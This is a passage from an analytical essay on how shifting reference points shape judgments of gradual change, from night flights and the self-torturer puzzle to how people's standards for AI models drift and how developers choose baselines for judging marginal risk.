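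Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, distinguishes keeping things as they are from letting events take their course. Suppose a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment can exactly offset the damage. Most people would use the treatment to keep intelligence at its present level. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and if nobody acts, intelligence will rise above its original level. Few people would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who would use the treatment but not add the poison have a strong reason to support the same improvement even if there had never been any poison.

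They also imagine a series of such disasters. After ten, with each treatment adding 5 points of intelligence, people would end up 50 points above where they started. Each time, people would have used the treatment to protect their current level, then let events take their course as the poison faded. So they could preserve the status quo, in one sense or the other, at every decision and still move far from their original state.

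Nebel accepts that the reversal test can detect irrational preferences, but he argues that some preferences for the status quo are rational because people can have good reason to favor valuable things that already exist. For example, residents might want to keep an old church instead of replacing it with a slightly finer one. If the finer church had been there all along, they would have wanted to keep that. Their preference depends on which church exists, but on Nebel's view this need not make it a mistake.

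He also argues that better information would not always remove the bias. Someone may know everything relevant about both churches and still prefer the existing one. That preference is hard to criticize under a theory in which the only test of a preference is whether a well-informed person would keep it.

Nebel's defense applies only to existing things of value. It could justify protecting an old church or a quiet neighborhood, but doesn't obviously justify keeping ten night flights because an airport happens to have them. It also gives only limited support for a fixed baseline. If the town replaces its church anyway, the old one no longer exists, and residents may in time have the same kind of reason to protect the new one.

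## Judging a series of small steps

A resident who has fully adapted to the latest night flight no longer counts the earlier ones, but that alone doesn't make her accept the next. If she would refuse one more flight judged on its own, she will refuse it every time the airport proposes it. She will accept a large total change only if each step is small enough to pass whatever test she applies and she never adds the steps up.

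### A rule that accepts every step

Suppose a resident near an airport accepts any step that worsens things by less than 6. The airport proposes one more flight each year for twenty years, and each flight worsens things by 5. She accepts all twenty, and the total change is 100. If she had instead set a limit of 40, measured from the quiet nights at the start, she would have accepted eight flights and refused the ninth, which would have brought the total to 45.

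Under the single-step rule, the total she accepts depends on how the airport divides the change. She would accept 100 in twenty steps of 5 but refuse the first of ten steps of 10. She would also accept 200 in forty steps of 5, because the rule puts no limit on the total. An AI developer would be using the same rule if it always took its latest model as the baseline and approved every new model with a small marginal risk (the risk a model adds relative to the chosen baseline).

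The rule can be sensible when steps are unrelated. Suppose an objection takes 6 units of the resident's time and trouble and stops one flight that would do her 5 units of harm. She is right not to object. But if one objection at the start could have stopped the whole series, the same effort would have spared her 100 units of harm.

So far, her reference point has caught up completely between flights. If she adapts more slowly, she will still feel some of the loss from earlier flights when the airport proposes the next one. The table below uses the updating rule from the section on experience and assumes that she refuses any flight that would leave her 6 or more below her reference point. The airport makes a proposal every year, even after a refusal.

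| How she judges each proposal | Flights accepted in twenty years | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| From the latest state, limit of 6 | 20 | 100 |
| From a reference point with an adaptation rate of 0.9, limit of 6 | 20 | 100 |
| Same, adaptation rate of 0.5 | 7 | 35 |
| Same, adaptation rate of 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| From the starting state, limit of 6 | 1 | 5 |
| From the starting state, limit of 40 | 8 | 40 |

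At a rate of 0.5, the first flight leaves her 5 below her reference point. By the next year the gap is 2.5, and another flight would raise it to 7.5, so she refuses. A year later a flight would raise it to 6.25, and she refuses again. The year after that, a flight would raise it to 5.6, so she accepts, and from then on she accepts every third proposal. The airport will have all twenty flights after 58 years. Her refusals only delay the series, whereas a limit measured from the starting state would end it.

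She never refuses a proposal if the gap settles at 6 or less. The gap settles at the step size divided by the adaptation rate, so she would have to absorb at least five-sixths of each loss before the next proposal. In the experiments by Arkes and colleagues, responses to the first questionnaire implied that people had absorbed 42% of a loss, and results from the first paid game implied 89%. She would accept every flight without a pause only at the higher rate.

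### Twenty small losses or one large one

Prospect theory gives a reason to expect the opposite, that people will mind a gradual harm more than a sudden one. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), Thaler reasoned from the value function's diminishing sensitivity that two losses hurt more if a person feels them separately than if she combines them. He asked students to compare a man who gets two letters on the same day, one saying he owes $100 in federal tax and the other $50 in state tax, with a man who gets a single letter saying he owes $150. About three-quarters of the students thought the man with two letters would be more upset.

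The 1992 formula shows how large the effect could be for a total loss of 100:

| How the loss arrives | Value of each part | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| One loss of 100 | −129.5 | −129.5 |
| Five losses of 20 | −31.4 | −157.1 |
| Twenty losses of 5 | −9.3 | −185.5 |
| A hundred losses of 1 | −2.25 | −225.0 |

Splitting a loss into n equal parts multiplies its total value by n^0.12, so twenty parts hurt about 43% more than one.

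A moving reference point keeps the twenty losses separate. If the resident's reference point moves to the new level after each flight, every flight feels like a loss of 9.3. If it stays at the starting state, the first flight still feels like a loss of 9.3, but the twentieth adds only 5.7. A fixed reference point protects her against a long series only if she judges the total change from the start. If she considers only how much worse the next flight would make her feel, she may find the twentieth easier to accept than the first.

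Prospect theory alone therefore does not predict that people feel gradual harm less. They would feel it less if some steps fell below a threshold and moved the reference point without being felt. In the example, the resident's total felt loss would be 120.6 if she noticed thirteen of the twenty flights and 129.8 if she noticed fourteen, compared with 129.5 for a sudden change. So the gradual change hurts her less only if at least seven flights go unnoticed.

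People may have a threshold for objecting as well as one for noticing. A resident who doesn't notice the flights feels no loss. One who notices each flight but thinks it too small to complain about loses 185.5, more than if all the flights had come at once. Neither resident complains, so the airport can't tell from the lack of complaints whether people have noticed the flights.

Later evidence complicates Thaler's rule. When Thaler and Eric Johnson (1990) asked people whether two losses would be more upsetting on the same day or some time apart, most said the same day. If the second loss hurt less because it came on top of the first, people should prefer both at once. Thaler and Johnson suggested that a recent loss instead makes people more sensitive to the next, so spacing losses out would help by giving people time to recover. If so, a slow series of harms would be easier to bear than the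 formula implies, even with no threshold. However, the study asked only about imagined losses.

### Experiments on gradual and abrupt change

Researchers can test whether gradual change affects people's responses by bringing some to a final state in small steps and others to the same state in one jump, then comparing the two groups. Several have done this in studies of dishonesty.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave 76 people a task modeled on auditing. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of its value. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round,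 so both groups saw the same last six estimates.

Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so a $14 estimate paid 56 cents. One time in ten, a computer checked the estimate, and participants lost $5 if they had approved it and it was off by more than 10%. Someone who knew that a $14 estimate was off by that much could therefore expect to gain only about 6 cents by approving it.

Participants approved 52% of the last six estimates when the estimates had risen gradually and 24% when they had jumped. The signed statement had given all participants a fixed standard, which the gradual estimates had already broken in the fourth round, at $11.21.

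A second study by Gino and Bazerman suggested that this was partly a change in belief. Another 74 people approved or rejected estimates for twelve rounds, then made their own and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump. People in the abrupt group had seen ten accurate estimates, so they had more chance to learn what $10 in pennies looks like. Those in the gradual group may have honestly thought the jars held more than they did.

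These results now carry little weight. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers, that he no longer stands by the article's claims. He reported that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the article and that it did not confirm the original results. In the same entry, *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, he wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

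In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of cheating by others. They proposed that small offenses lead to larger ones through moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. Big Think quotes figures that appear to come from this research. Participants solved problems over three rounds. When the reward for cheating grew gradually, 50% cheated in the first round for 25 cents a problem, and 60% in the last for $2.50 a problem. Among people who could cheat only in the last round, about 30% did.

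This is a large difference, but the groups differed in more than the size of the final step. By the last round, people in the gradual group had already had two chances to cheat, and those who took them may have learned that nothing happened. They may have lowered their estimate of the risk rather than their standard of honesty. Another of the team's experiments is consistent with this. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researchers prevented cheating by having participants think about risk and bad outcomes just beforehand. This may have made the danger seem greater, but it could also have made people more careful about their standards.

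Bribery experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2017), reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, gave the opposite result. Players in a bidding game could bribe a public official to favor them. *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two versions of the game. In one, players could pay for a vacation for the official and win all the later rounds. In the other, they could first invite the official to a banquet, which secured a quarter of the rounds, and later add the vacation to secure the rest. Both options cost the same overall.

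Across four experiments, players were more likely to commit the severe bribery when they could do it in a single step. The Association for Psychological Science reports the same pattern in the second experiment, which added a condition where the second corrupt act was less severe than the first. Neither the payoffs nor the players' evaluations of the acts could explain the difference.

Thaler's rule is one possible explanation. A player on the gradual path has to go against her conscience twice, and two separate losses should hurt more than one. But if guilt grows with the advantage a player buys, the value function implies that splitting the advantage into a quarter and three-quarters raises her total guilt by only about 7%. It seems more likely that each new decision gave players another chance to stop, or that one big opportunity was easier to excuse than a repeated practice.

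The gradual path in this game had only two steps, and the second was three times as large as the first, so the game doesn't test a series in which every step is too small to notice. Köbis and colleagues do show that a smaller first step does not always make a larger one easier. People who have to choose again at each step may reconsider each time.

The two studies of people's own misconduct also differ from the resident's case because their participants decided whether to do something wrong for money, while she judges something that happens to her. Gino and Bazerman's design is closer to her case because people judged changes made by someone else. But the replication failed, so these experiments provide little direct support for the claim that observers accept gradual change more readily.

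### When the cases people judge become rarer

People also judge single cases by sorting them into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable. If recent experience shifts the boundary between these categories, people can judge the same level of harm acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, first showed this with colored dots. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. At the start, half the dots came from the blue half of a purple-to-blue range. For some participants, this share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants for whom the share stayed at half hardly changed their answers.

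The effect also occurred in judgments of research ethics. In another experiment, 84 students decided whether to approve 240 short proposals for studies on human volunteers. Some proposals were clearly harmless, some were clearly unethical, and some were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant that supposedly relieves itching but really causes it. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, participants became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

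In these experiments, people became stricter as things improved. A person who judged the remaining cases might therefore underestimate the progress. When Levari and colleagues instead raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, participants became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, people who see more and more bad cases may stop counting the milder ones as bad, though the evidence for this loosening of standards comes from only 22 people looking at dots.

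In one experiment, the effect was about the same whether the share of blue dots fell to 6% all at once or in stages over 150 dots. With only 37 participants in three conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that what people counted as blue depended on the dots they had seen recently, and would have shifted even if the change had been easy to notice. Neither warnings, instructions to be consistent, nor the chance of a $10 bonus for consistency prevented the effect.

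A leading explanation is range–frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe. The theory holds that people judge a case partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among recent ones. With equal weight on the two, a rule of this kind is:

J = 0.5 × (position in the range) + 0.5 × (share of recent cases that are lower)

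Suppose blueness runs from 0 to 1 and a person calls a dot blue if J is above 0.5. When dots are spread evenly, a dot at 0.5 lies halfway along the range and is bluer than half the others, so the boundary is at 0.5. When only 6% of the dots come from the blue half, a dot at 0.5 is bluer than 94% of the others, and its J rises to 0.72. The boundary falls to about 0.35, so the person now calls many dots blue that they used to call purple.

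Under the same rule, a fixed level of harm looks milder as a series steadily worsens. For example, a level of 50 is the worst so far when the series first reaches it, but only halfway along the range by the time the series reaches 100. The newest step, however, is always the worst yet, so it always gets the highest possible rating. The theory can therefore explain why people stop objecting to what they used to find unacceptable, but not why they would fail to object to the latest step.

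The effect also depends on whether people learn when they are wrong. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. When they learned after every dot whether their answer was correct, the shift reversed and they called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are rarely answering "blue" and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their errors are false alarms and become more cautious.

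Even without feedback, the effect may not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies by Devine and colleagues in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also cite Levari (2022), in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer category included more extreme cases. That fits the theory, because the extreme cases would place an ambiguous case lower in the range, offsetting its higher rank.

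### The self-torturer

A person might accept every step even if she sees exactly where the series leads. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0, which is off, to 1,000. The current increases so little from one setting to the next that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may try out all the settings, then must either stay where he is or move up by one. He gets $10,000 for each move and can never move down.

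Every week he seems to have a good reason to move up, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But at the highest settings he is in such pain that he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are circular, so whatever setting he is at, he would trade it for another.

His problem isn't that he has forgotten the starting state. He can compare it with his current setting every week, but this comparison doesn't tell him when to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that each $10,000 is worth 1 unit to him and that the pain at setting n costs him n²/500 units:

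| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 750 | 750 | 1,125 | −375 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

His best stopping point is 250, because each step after that adds more pain than the money is worth. If he stops only when he is worse off than at the start, he goes past 500. The pain never rises by as much as 4 units in one step, so a man who ignored every increase below 6 would go all the way to 1,000.

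These numbers rest on the assumption that each step adds a definite amount of pain, which some of Quinn's critics defend. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) and, later, Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) deny that a rational person must prefer to take every step. Two settings that feel the same side by side may still differ in how they compare with a third. If the man can't tell setting 39 from 0 but can tell setting 40 from 0, then 39 and 40 differ in a way he can detect.

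His sensations may vary from day to day, so that no setting is the first he can tell from 0. He can still compare settings by how often each feels worse than 0. If setting 1 almost never does and setting 1,000 always does, the frequency must rise somewhere in between. Each rise is a small but real harm, and enough of them can outweigh the money.

Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain why every step seems attractive. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore it and decide by the other. The man ignores the tiny increase in pain and compares only the money. This habit is usually a harmless way to save effort, but it goes wrong when he repeats the choice a thousand times. The habit works much like the resident's threshold of 6, except that the man ignores the harm in each step because a benefit comes with it.

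Quinn accepted that the man might prefer each next setting to the one before. He proposed that, before starting, the man compare settings far enough apart for him to feel the difference and choose a reasonable stopping point, then keep to it. One more step will still look better when he gets there, but Quinn argued that the man foresaw this when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to abandon it.

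This advice would give him a far better result than deciding week by week, but critics can ask why a past plan should outweigh what he now prefers. The stopping point may also be somewhat arbitrary. If he has settled on 250, he can hardly claim that going to 251 would be a disaster, and at 251 the same would be true of going to 252. The plan works only if he treats its limit as fixed, even though he could reasonably have chosen a slightly different one.

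Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) locate the problem in the man's goal of living without serious pain. This goal is vague, since no single setting marks the point at which he fails to achieve it. They compare such goals to long projects, such as writing a book, whose success doesn't depend on any single moment. A writer may take any particular afternoon off but can't take every afternoon off and still finish the book. Similarly, the man may be permitted to take each particular step but required to stop before the pain becomes serious. On this view, he can go wrong over the whole series even if nobody can identify a single step that was a mistake.

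## How people's standards for AI have moved

Progress in AI also comes as a long series of mostly small steps. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8. The company's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026 and still leading the index in June, scores 161.3, which is 35.5 points higher.

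Models broke the record 22 times along the way, with a median step of about 1.0 point. This count treats two models released on the same day as two steps. Counting only the best model on each date gives 16 steps, with a median of about 1.5 points. (Epoch counts 17.) Either way, someone who compares each new leader with the one before it usually sees less than a twentieth of the total change. If the same progress had come in three yearly releases, each would have raised the record by about 12 points.

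The record rose in uneven steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They raised it by 6.6 points, and the full o1 raised it by another 6.2 in December. These three models account for more than a third of the total rise.

Many of the other steps are too small to measure reliably. The confidence intervals for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025, overlap (144.4 to 153.0 and 147.3 to 156.3). Epoch counts any increase as a new record, and scores shift slightly when it adds benchmarks. The total change is clear, because the top of GPT-4's interval (133.4) is 25 points below the bottom of GPT-5.5 Pro's (158.4).

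Suppose a person's reference point starts at GPT-4's score and, after each new record, moves halfway to that record before the next one is set. She feels a gap of 10 points when the full o1 arrives, 3 or 4 when GPT-5 arrives, and 5 when GPT-5.5 Pro arrives. She reacts most strongly to o1, although the record rises by more than 18 points after that. This is only an illustration, because people don't experience index points directly, but it does predict that GPT-5 would seem less impressive than o1.

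### The reception of GPT-5

Many people were disappointed with GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects some of the headlines. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

How large a step GPT-5 was depends on the model it is compared with:

| Earlier model | Its score | GPT-5's lead |
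|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 24.2 |

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is about eight times its lead over o3. Epoch AI separately found dramatic gains on the benchmarks people cared about at the time, both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But by the time GPT-5 came out, the public already had most of the improvement over GPT-4 through models with other names, such as o3.

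The row for GPT-4o complicates this, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model from mid-2024 until 2025. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out. So for most ChatGPT users, GPT-5 should have been a large step even from the latest model they knew. They may not have seen the full improvement, since GPT-5's score comes from tests at high reasoning effort, and ChatGPT automatically set the amount of reasoning for each question. Still, people who had followed every release had the most reason to find the step small.

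Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that progress can feel slow because releases are so frequent and each step is smaller. But a small step is still a gain. People are disappointed only if a new model falls below their reference point, and GPT-5 doesn't fall below o3.

Expectations alone can make an improvement disappointing. In the expectation model described earlier, with losses counted double, GPT-5's 2.9-point lead over o3 is worth 5.8 to someone who expected no improvement and −3.7 to someone who expected another step like the full o1's 6.2 points.

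People had several reasons to expect a lot from GPT-5. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that everyone had expected GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 and was much larger than GPT-4, to be called GPT-5, but that OpenAI held the name back because the model performed poorly. It adds that o1 probably deserved the name because it improved dramatically on earlier models. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, calls the new model an incremental step that should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. Altman sometimes said that the aim was usability, not a leap in capabilities, but according to AI as Normal Technology, constant hype drowned this out.

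The name GPT-5 probably encouraged people to mix two baselines. They expected an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would have been reasonable for the 29 months since GPT-4. But they compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old. Someone who did this would be disappointed even if progress had been steady.

GPT-5 did much better in direct comparisons. Interconnects reports that it ranked first in every category on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people compare answers from anonymous models. So people could prefer GPT-5's answers in a side-by-side comparison and still think the model fell short. This fits with people having expected more better than it fits with their failing to notice the improvement, though the voters and the critics may have been different people.

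Some complaints about GPT-5 had little to do with how much it improved on the previous model. OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without notice, and the system that chose between its versions failed at launch, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes. Futurism reports that users who were attached to the previous model's friendly tone found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI restored paying customers' access to earlier models and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. These users had lost something they liked, and a more capable model might have upset them just as much.

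### Wonders becoming routine

Two months before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described this shift in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025. He says that most people got used to remarkable AI systems after some initial shock, and that they quickly go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect.

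Altman describes two different changes. When a wonder becomes routine, people's reference point has risen to what AI can already do, so the next improvement should still feel like a gain. Once people start to wonder when AI will write a novel, their standard has risen above what it can already do. A model that writes a good short story would then improve on one that writes a good paragraph, but it would still disappoint people who are waiting for a novel. Altman's account therefore implies that a company should expect complaints even if it keeps improving its models.

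Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubts that people are used to AI. He admits he hasn't had time to work out everything the best current models can do, and he thinks busy people pick up a few easy uses, take them for granted and ignore the rest. If he is right, people may seem calm about AI because they don't know what it can do, and a demonstration might still astonish them. People who had adapted would know what the systems can do and no longer find it remarkable.

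Altman's essay is also meant to persuade. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* suggests that he makes radical change easier to accept by presenting it as gradual. He offers no measurements, and he runs a company that would benefit from a calm public. His description may still be accurate, but it needs independent evidence.

### Votes on models that never changed

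The best evidence that standards have moved comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a preprint about Chatbot Arena. It starts from the common complaint that a chatbot has got worse. Companies sometimes do change the model behind a chatbot's name, so the study looked only at models that stayed the same.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt and receive answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting, so a model's fame or marketing can't directly raise their expectations of its answer.

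Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of "frozen" models, which were either dated versions that companies had promised not to change or models whose files anyone could download. They compared each pair only with itself at other times. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair it rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

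A simpler check gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a threshold. If q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality she will accept, then she votes "both are bad" when

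max(q₁, q₂) < r

Suppose a rater judges one answer to be a 6 and another a 4. If her threshold for an acceptable answer is 5, she votes for the 6. If her threshold is 7, she rejects both, although she would still prefer the 6 if she had to choose.

The 2024 votes are consistent with this. Among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend (0.00 points a month), and its total change over those months was probably no more than 1.9 points in either direction. The share of "both are bad" votes grew by roughly 14 points over the same months. Rankings were less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during months with few votes and few models.

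The models on the site improved a great deal over the period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet people rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the start, with "both are bad" making up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

A steady share doesn't mean that people's standards had caught up completely. Under the updating rule, a person who adapts slowly could also end up just as satisfied one month as the next, but with a larger gap between the models' quality and her standard than someone who adapts quickly.

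### Who became harsher

The average could have risen just because enthusiastic early users left and more critical ones replaced them. To check this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who had used the site over at least a month. The share rose by 1.90 points a month when they compared each voter's votes over time. It rose by 2.30 points a month when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models, though only 11,642 votes allowed this comparison.

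Newcomers became harsher too. With each month, newcomers' first recorded votes on a given pair became 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". In August 2024, newcomers were 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers in their first vote than newcomers judging the same pair in May 2023.

The students in Mannheim gave the first price in a series a large and lasting weight. A person who starts using AI in 2024 joins the series much later, and her first model may already be better than anything available in 2023. Newcomers could therefore move the public's standard even if every individual remembered her own starting point perfectly. They may also have been different kinds of people from the earlier users, which the data can't rule out.

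People were not harsher in their next vote after seeing a strong model. The site chose which models each voter saw, so Chen and colleagues could treat the strength of the previous pair almost as an experiment. When the better model in that pair was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, a change that could easily be zero. When they compared votes by the same person, the chance fell by 0.25 percentage points, so the next verdict was slightly milder.

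The arrival of a new top model had no consistent effect either. The share fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, then rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared in May. This suggests that people's standards build up over many encounters, as in Helson's adaptation-level theory, rather than jumping to the level of the best model they have just seen.

### Other explanations for the votes

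Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether something other than the voters had changed. The next table shows the main results.

| Possible cause | Votes analyzed or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| None (main result) | All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and conversation | 1.57 |
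| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Trend within periods between any two page changes | 1.03 |
| A few very active voters | Most active 1% removed | 1.65 |

Changes in the prompts are the hardest of these causes to rule out. People may ask more difficult questions as they learn what AI can do, and an unchanged model would then give worse answers. A single AI model rated the difficulty of every prompt using the same written criteria, so the ratings should not have drifted. But difficulty that the ratings missed could still matter, and the public data do not include the prompts needed to check for it.

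The researchers estimate that unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes they assume the prompts could explain, and it falls to 2.7 if they assume the prompts could explain more. Harder prompts could plausibly account for part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

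A company can also run an unchanged model with different instructions or a different limit on the length of its answers. Such changes would often affect how much the model wrote, so Chen and colleagues looked separately at eight models whose answers had stayed about the same length. They also checked for effects of changes to the website, using the public record of 56 changes to the voting page's code. The share of "both are bad" votes kept rising between those changes, and it jumped no more at the major ones than at arbitrary dates.

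The trend was positive in every version of the analysis, but estimates of its size ranged from about 1.0 to 2.6 points a month. Its direction is therefore much more certain than its exact size.

### Correcting for the drift

If the standard moves in the same way for every model, researchers can measure the shift on some models and subtract it from the results for others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rises from 10% to 20% over six months, while the share on other frozen pairs rises by 9 points. Researchers would then attribute 9 points of the model's 10-point rise to the changed standard and only 1 point to the model itself.

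Chen and colleagues analyzed 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Seventeen seemed to get significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. They then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include the model in question and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

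The correction shows that the drift was shared, but not that it came from the voters. If everyone had started asking harder questions, the verdicts on all the models would also have become harsher together, and the correction would have removed that too. The evidence for a change in the voters comes from the other tests.

### What the votes leave open

The votes end in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models appeared, and 92% of them are from 2024. The pair of models in a typical vote stayed on the site for only about two months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

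Voters' identities are also uncertain because the site recognized them by network address. A whole household or office can share one address, and one person can use several. Some of the change "within voters" may therefore be a difference between people who shared a connection.

Even if the voters did change, they may not have raised their standards. A voter who has learned to check for invented references will reject an answer she used to accept, but she would have rejected it before if she had known the references were invented. In the threshold formula, her r is the same but she now sees a lower q. Chen and colleagues count both a higher r and a lower perceived q as becoming pickier because they can't separate the two in their data, but only a rise in r is a shift in the reference point. They suggest giving people answers with known flaws to measure how much better people have become at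 noticing flaws.

The data also can't show that better models caused the change. The average quality of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

A higher standard can also be reasonable. Someone who knows she can get a better answer elsewhere for the same price has good reason to reject one that would have satisfied her a year earlier, though she would be wrong to conclude from this that the old model had become worse.

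The results support only part of the claim that each new step looks small. An unchanged model looked worse as the models around it improved, so people's standard was not fixed. But in 2024 people recognized the stronger of two models as often as before, so they could still see a difference.

### Does concern about risk fade too?

The Arena votes concern the quality of answers, and people may adapt differently to risk. As the models improved, people's standards rose and they became harder to please. If AI becomes more dangerous, the same kind of adaptation would make people more tolerant of the danger, as with the resident who gets used to night flights. There is much less evidence that people become more tolerant as things get worse, which Levari and colleagues tested only in a small experiment with dots. People also can't see a growing chance of an accident the way they can immediately see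 a bad answer.

Disappointment with AI's quality could also reduce concern by making people think progress has stalled. Obsolete argues that AI safety got so much attention in early 2023 largely because people thought AI was further along than they had realized and was advancing fast, and that GPT-5 had the opposite effect. Someone who concluded from GPT-5 that progress had stalled might reasonably worry less without having got used to any risk. If that conclusion were wrong, the mistake would be a factual one. AI as Normal Technology objects that a single product update is weak evidence about the course of AI, and the comparison with GPT-4 supports the same point.

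Opinion surveys can measure concern more directly. Faster, Please! cites Pew Research Center findings that 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. The public doesn't seem to have become comfortable with AI. But a single survey can't show whether concern is rising or fading, and people can dislike AI for reasons other than its dangers.

Repeated surveys would be a better test. Simple habituation means reacting less and less to the same thing, so steady or rising concern would count against it as a full account of public opinion. It would not rule out a moving reference point, because AI itself keeps changing. Suppose a person thinks the risk grows by 10 units a year, and each year her reference point moves halfway toward the current level. Her concern, measured as the gap just before each adjustment, levels off at 20. She would give a survey much the same answer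 after ten years as after five, although by her own estimate the risk had grown from 50 to 100.

Falling concern would also be ambiguous, because people might have got used to the danger or learned that some of their fears were wrong. A survey could help separate these explanations by asking the same people every year how much the same described system worried them and how likely they thought it was to cause harm. If their worry declined but they still thought harm was just as likely, habituation would be the more likely cause.

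## Baselines in AI developers' release decisions

AI developers also choose a baseline when they decide whether to release a model. They can assess its absolute risk, which is how dangerous the world would be with the model in it, or its marginal risk, which is how much danger the model would add. Marginal risk depends on what they compare the model with.

Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack in a given year is 1% without modern AI, 1.8% with the models people can already use, and 2% once a new model comes out. The new model's marginal risk is 1 percentage point against the first baseline and 0.2 points against the second.

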